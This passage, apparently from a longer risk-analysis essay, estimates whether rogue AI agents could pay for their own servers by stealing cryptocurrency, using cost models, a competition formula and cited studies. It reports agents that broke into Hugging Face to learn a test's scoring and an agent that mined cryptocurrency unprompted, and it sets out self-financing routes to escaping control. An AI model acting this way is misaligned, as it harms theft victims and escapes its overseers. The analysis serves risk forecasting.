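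An agent can't attend a meeting in person, which rules out thefts like the one from Drift. That excludes a few very large hauls, but most of the hacks TRM counted in early 2026 exploited contract code and required no meeting. The agent could also hire someone to attend, though that person might then rob it or report it.

Finding a broker may be harder. The Munchables thieves, who were better at code than at laundering, returned nearly everything. An agent could avoid needing a broker by paying for computing directly, but only if it finds a willing provider and can move the stolen money to a blockchain where the provider accepts it. The Munchables money got stuck before reaching such a blockchain.

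The human record also consists almost entirely of successes, whereas in the 2025 scan each agent found a usable flaw in only two of 2,849 contracts. A forecaster who counts only successful thefts could therefore overestimate the value of an attempt by a factor of hundreds. For contract exploits, low costs offset part of the low success rate, and an agent that tests its attack on a private copy of a blockchain can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. Each failed attack on an exchange's staff, however, may warn the company.

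An agent that loses its last server stops running, whereas a human thief whose rented server goes offline still has his brain, his skills and probably his money. If the agent pays a month's rent in advance and providers close its account halfway through the month on average, each closure costs about $27,700 in lost rent, and six a year would raise its costs by a quarter. The larger problem is finding eight available GPUs somewhere else, which would have been very difficult in early 2026. Keeping a spare copy on another provider's machines would protect against this, but it would double the rent to $1.3 million a year, the equivalent of eight median thefts.

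### Advantages the agent has

Software can attempt exploits cheaply. Xiao and colleagues spent $1.22 per contract. They describe their total as a rough upper bound on the cost, because most of the money went on contracts where the agents found nothing, and better screening would avoid many of those. They also calculated that, with more efficient models, an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits from the same computing budget as six months earlier.

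Cheaper attempts would have made little difference to the scan's income, though, because the agents would have earned $3,694 even if the whole scan had been free. Higher GPU rents also offset some of the savings from using less computing. Renting an H200 cost 2.6 times as much in late October 2026 as in January, so an agent whose exploits needed 3.4 times less computing could run only about 1.3 times as many for the same money. The two changes happened in different periods, so this is only an illustration.

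The agent needs no wages, but it is not obviously cheaper to run than a small gang. In the earlier example, ten people working on the Drift theft for six months cost $500,000, while eight B300s cost $333,000 over the same period. The agent's advantage grows if one server can do the work of many people, which is probably true of reading code but not of gaining an engineer's trust. An agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through a hosted service would cost a small fraction of one salary.

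A state that wants foreign currency has reason to attack the richest exchanges, where security teams and tracing firms respond within minutes. An agent that needs only $666,000 a year has an advantage, because it could live on thefts too small to attract that kind of attention, and freezes seem to take a smaller share of small thefts. But half the thefts TRM counted in early 2026 brought in less than $219,000, which would cover the agent's costs for four months at most. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but probably worse at finding flaws.

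The advantage people mention most is that an agent can copy itself. Human groups can't double their staff overnight, but an agent can start another copy wherever it can get a server. Copies help with repetitive work such as emptying the Coldcard addresses, but they help less with finding flaws, because each copy searches the same contracts.

### Copies compete for the same money

Suppose that exploitable flaws hold a fixed amount of money each year, V, counting only what a thief could keep. There are n agents, each with a chance q of finding any given flaw, and each costs c a year to run. A flaw survives only if every agent misses it, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n if they search independently. The agents as a group therefore collect V × (1 − (1 − q)^n), and each one earns on average

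V × (1 − (1 − q)^n) / n − c

Identical copies that always find the same flaws do much worse. As a group, they find only what one copy would have found, so each earns

V × q / n − c

Smart contract exploits, which brought in at most $209 million in the first half of 2026, give an upper estimate for V. Doubling that figure and assuming thieves keep 78% gives $326 million a year. This assumes the agents reach every flaw before human thieves do. The table uses a q of 1% and shows each agent's income before computing costs.

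| Agents | Independent searches | Identical searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.26 million | $3.26 million |
| 10 | $3.12 million | $326,000 |
| 100 | $2.07 million | $32,600 |
| 1,000 | $326,000 | $3,260 |

If each agent paid $666,000 in rent, about 486 independent agents could break even, but only four identical ones could. Copies that share a server also share its rent, so the number of servers matters more than the number of copies.

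The evidence suggests that copies of one model behave more like identical searchers than independent ones. In the 2025 scan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found the same two flaws among 2,849 contracts, even though they came from different companies. Xiao and colleagues also found that newer models are more likely to find the best attack on an early try, so repeating a run adds less than it did a year earlier. An extra copy of the same model is therefore less useful too.

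Different models miss different flaws. In at least 12 of the 22 thefts in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, some agents spotted the flaw and others missed it. Agents that find the same flaw can also take different amounts from it, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did on the FPC contract. A mixed group of agents might therefore earn more than the figures in the identical column, though probably much less than those in the independent column.

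The pool grows as developers launch new contracts. Over six months in 2025 they launched more than 9.4 million on the blockchain that Xiao and colleagues scanned, but very few were worth attacking. About 73,500 were tokens of the standard type, and 39,000 of those had traded in September. Of these, 23,500 had published source code, and only 2,849 had at least $1,000 available for trading. At the scan's rate of one $1,847 exploit per 1,425 contracts, an agent would need about 513,000 such contracts to cover a year's rent, and that blockchain supplied them at a rate of about 5,700 a year.

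Better models could enlarge the pool by finding flaws that human thieves would have missed, as in products like Coldcard, where nobody reported the fault for five years. The first agent able to find them could do very well for a while. But other thieves and contract developers can soon rent or download similar models. Other people also found both of the scan's flaws, in one case four days after the agents did. In the formula, q therefore describes an agent's lead over everybody else searching at the same time, and a general improvement in AI doesn't necessarily give any one agent a lead.

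### Signs of AI in the thefts of 2026

No published case shows an agent stealing cryptocurrency to pay for its own computing. There is stronger evidence that people have used AI in thefts, including TRM Labs' findings on Drift and KelpDAO and the misuse of Binance's own AI tool.

Elliptic found that software had automated much of the laundering of the Binance money, but it saw no sign that an AI agent was making the decisions. On the ledger, a transfer looks the same whether a script, a person or an agent chose it. Activity was concentrated at particular hours, which fits people working shifts better than a program that runs all day, although a program could follow a schedule. The simplest explanation is that experienced launderers used ordinary scripts. If so, an agent would have no special advantage in moving coins, since human thieves have already automated the work.

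In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. The case is good evidence that agents can attack a real company without being told to, but weak evidence about theft. The agents were not after money, OpenAI was paying for the computing, and an attack of that kind doesn't require the agent to sell or hide anything.

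Motive matters to the estimate because the formula begins with the number of attempts. If agents rarely have a reason to steal, expected earnings are small even if they are good at it. Marino and Juels think a reason could easily arise. An agent told to pursue some other goal may find that coins are a shortcut, since they can pay for services, equipment or human help. Marino and Juels call this a possible consequence of badly specified goals, and it doesn't require the agent to care about money for its own sake. The nearest real example is the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to, but it took computing power rather than coins, and there is no report that it spent any coins.

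### Predicting harm from capability tests

Researchers disagree about how much a test score reveals about real damage. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a capability test identifies a danger but gives only part of the information needed to estimate how often it will happen. A forecaster also needs to know whether attackers would adopt the method and how much harm it would do. The paper lists four reasons for adoption: lower costs, larger scale, less need for expertise and a better chance of evading defenses.

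Their main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they admit that the cause is uncertain and that attackers may be slow to adopt new tools.

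The same could be true of theft by agents. If finding flaws is the limiting step, agents that score better on exploit benchmarks will earn more. If the limiting step is spending the coins or keeping a server, scores could double with little effect on income. The Munchables theft and the ease of tracing payments to a provider both suggest the second. However, the number of smart contract exploits rose sharply in 2026 as models improved, though better detection may account for some of the increase.

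The adoption argument also applies less well to an agent acting on its own. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether human criminals, who have habits, existing methods and a fear of being caught, will choose to use a tool. An unsponsored agent wouldn't be choosing between AI and an older method. The number of attempts would depend on whether any such agents exist and have a reason to steal.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling*, which Swanda co-wrote, also holds that benchmark scores alone don't measure risk, but it estimates the missing factors and multiplies them. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine experts estimated each factor in two rounds, with a discussion in between. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. All four factors (the number of attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage per attack) contributed to the increase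 across the models, and none was consistently the most important.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The paper notes that a probability must lie between zero and one, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. Similarly, in the estimates here, reasonable assumptions about the share kept differ by a factor of about two, but the number of agents, the number of attempts and the amount of exploitable money could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the human record provides the least evidence about those three.

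Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection therefore still applies to a factor-by-factor estimate if the factors are guesses. But writing the factors down lets people see which guess they disagree about. Someone who thinks that identical copies find different flaws can change the formula and see the number of self-supporting agents rise from four toward 486. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* recommends against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now, and the same caution applies to the numbers here.
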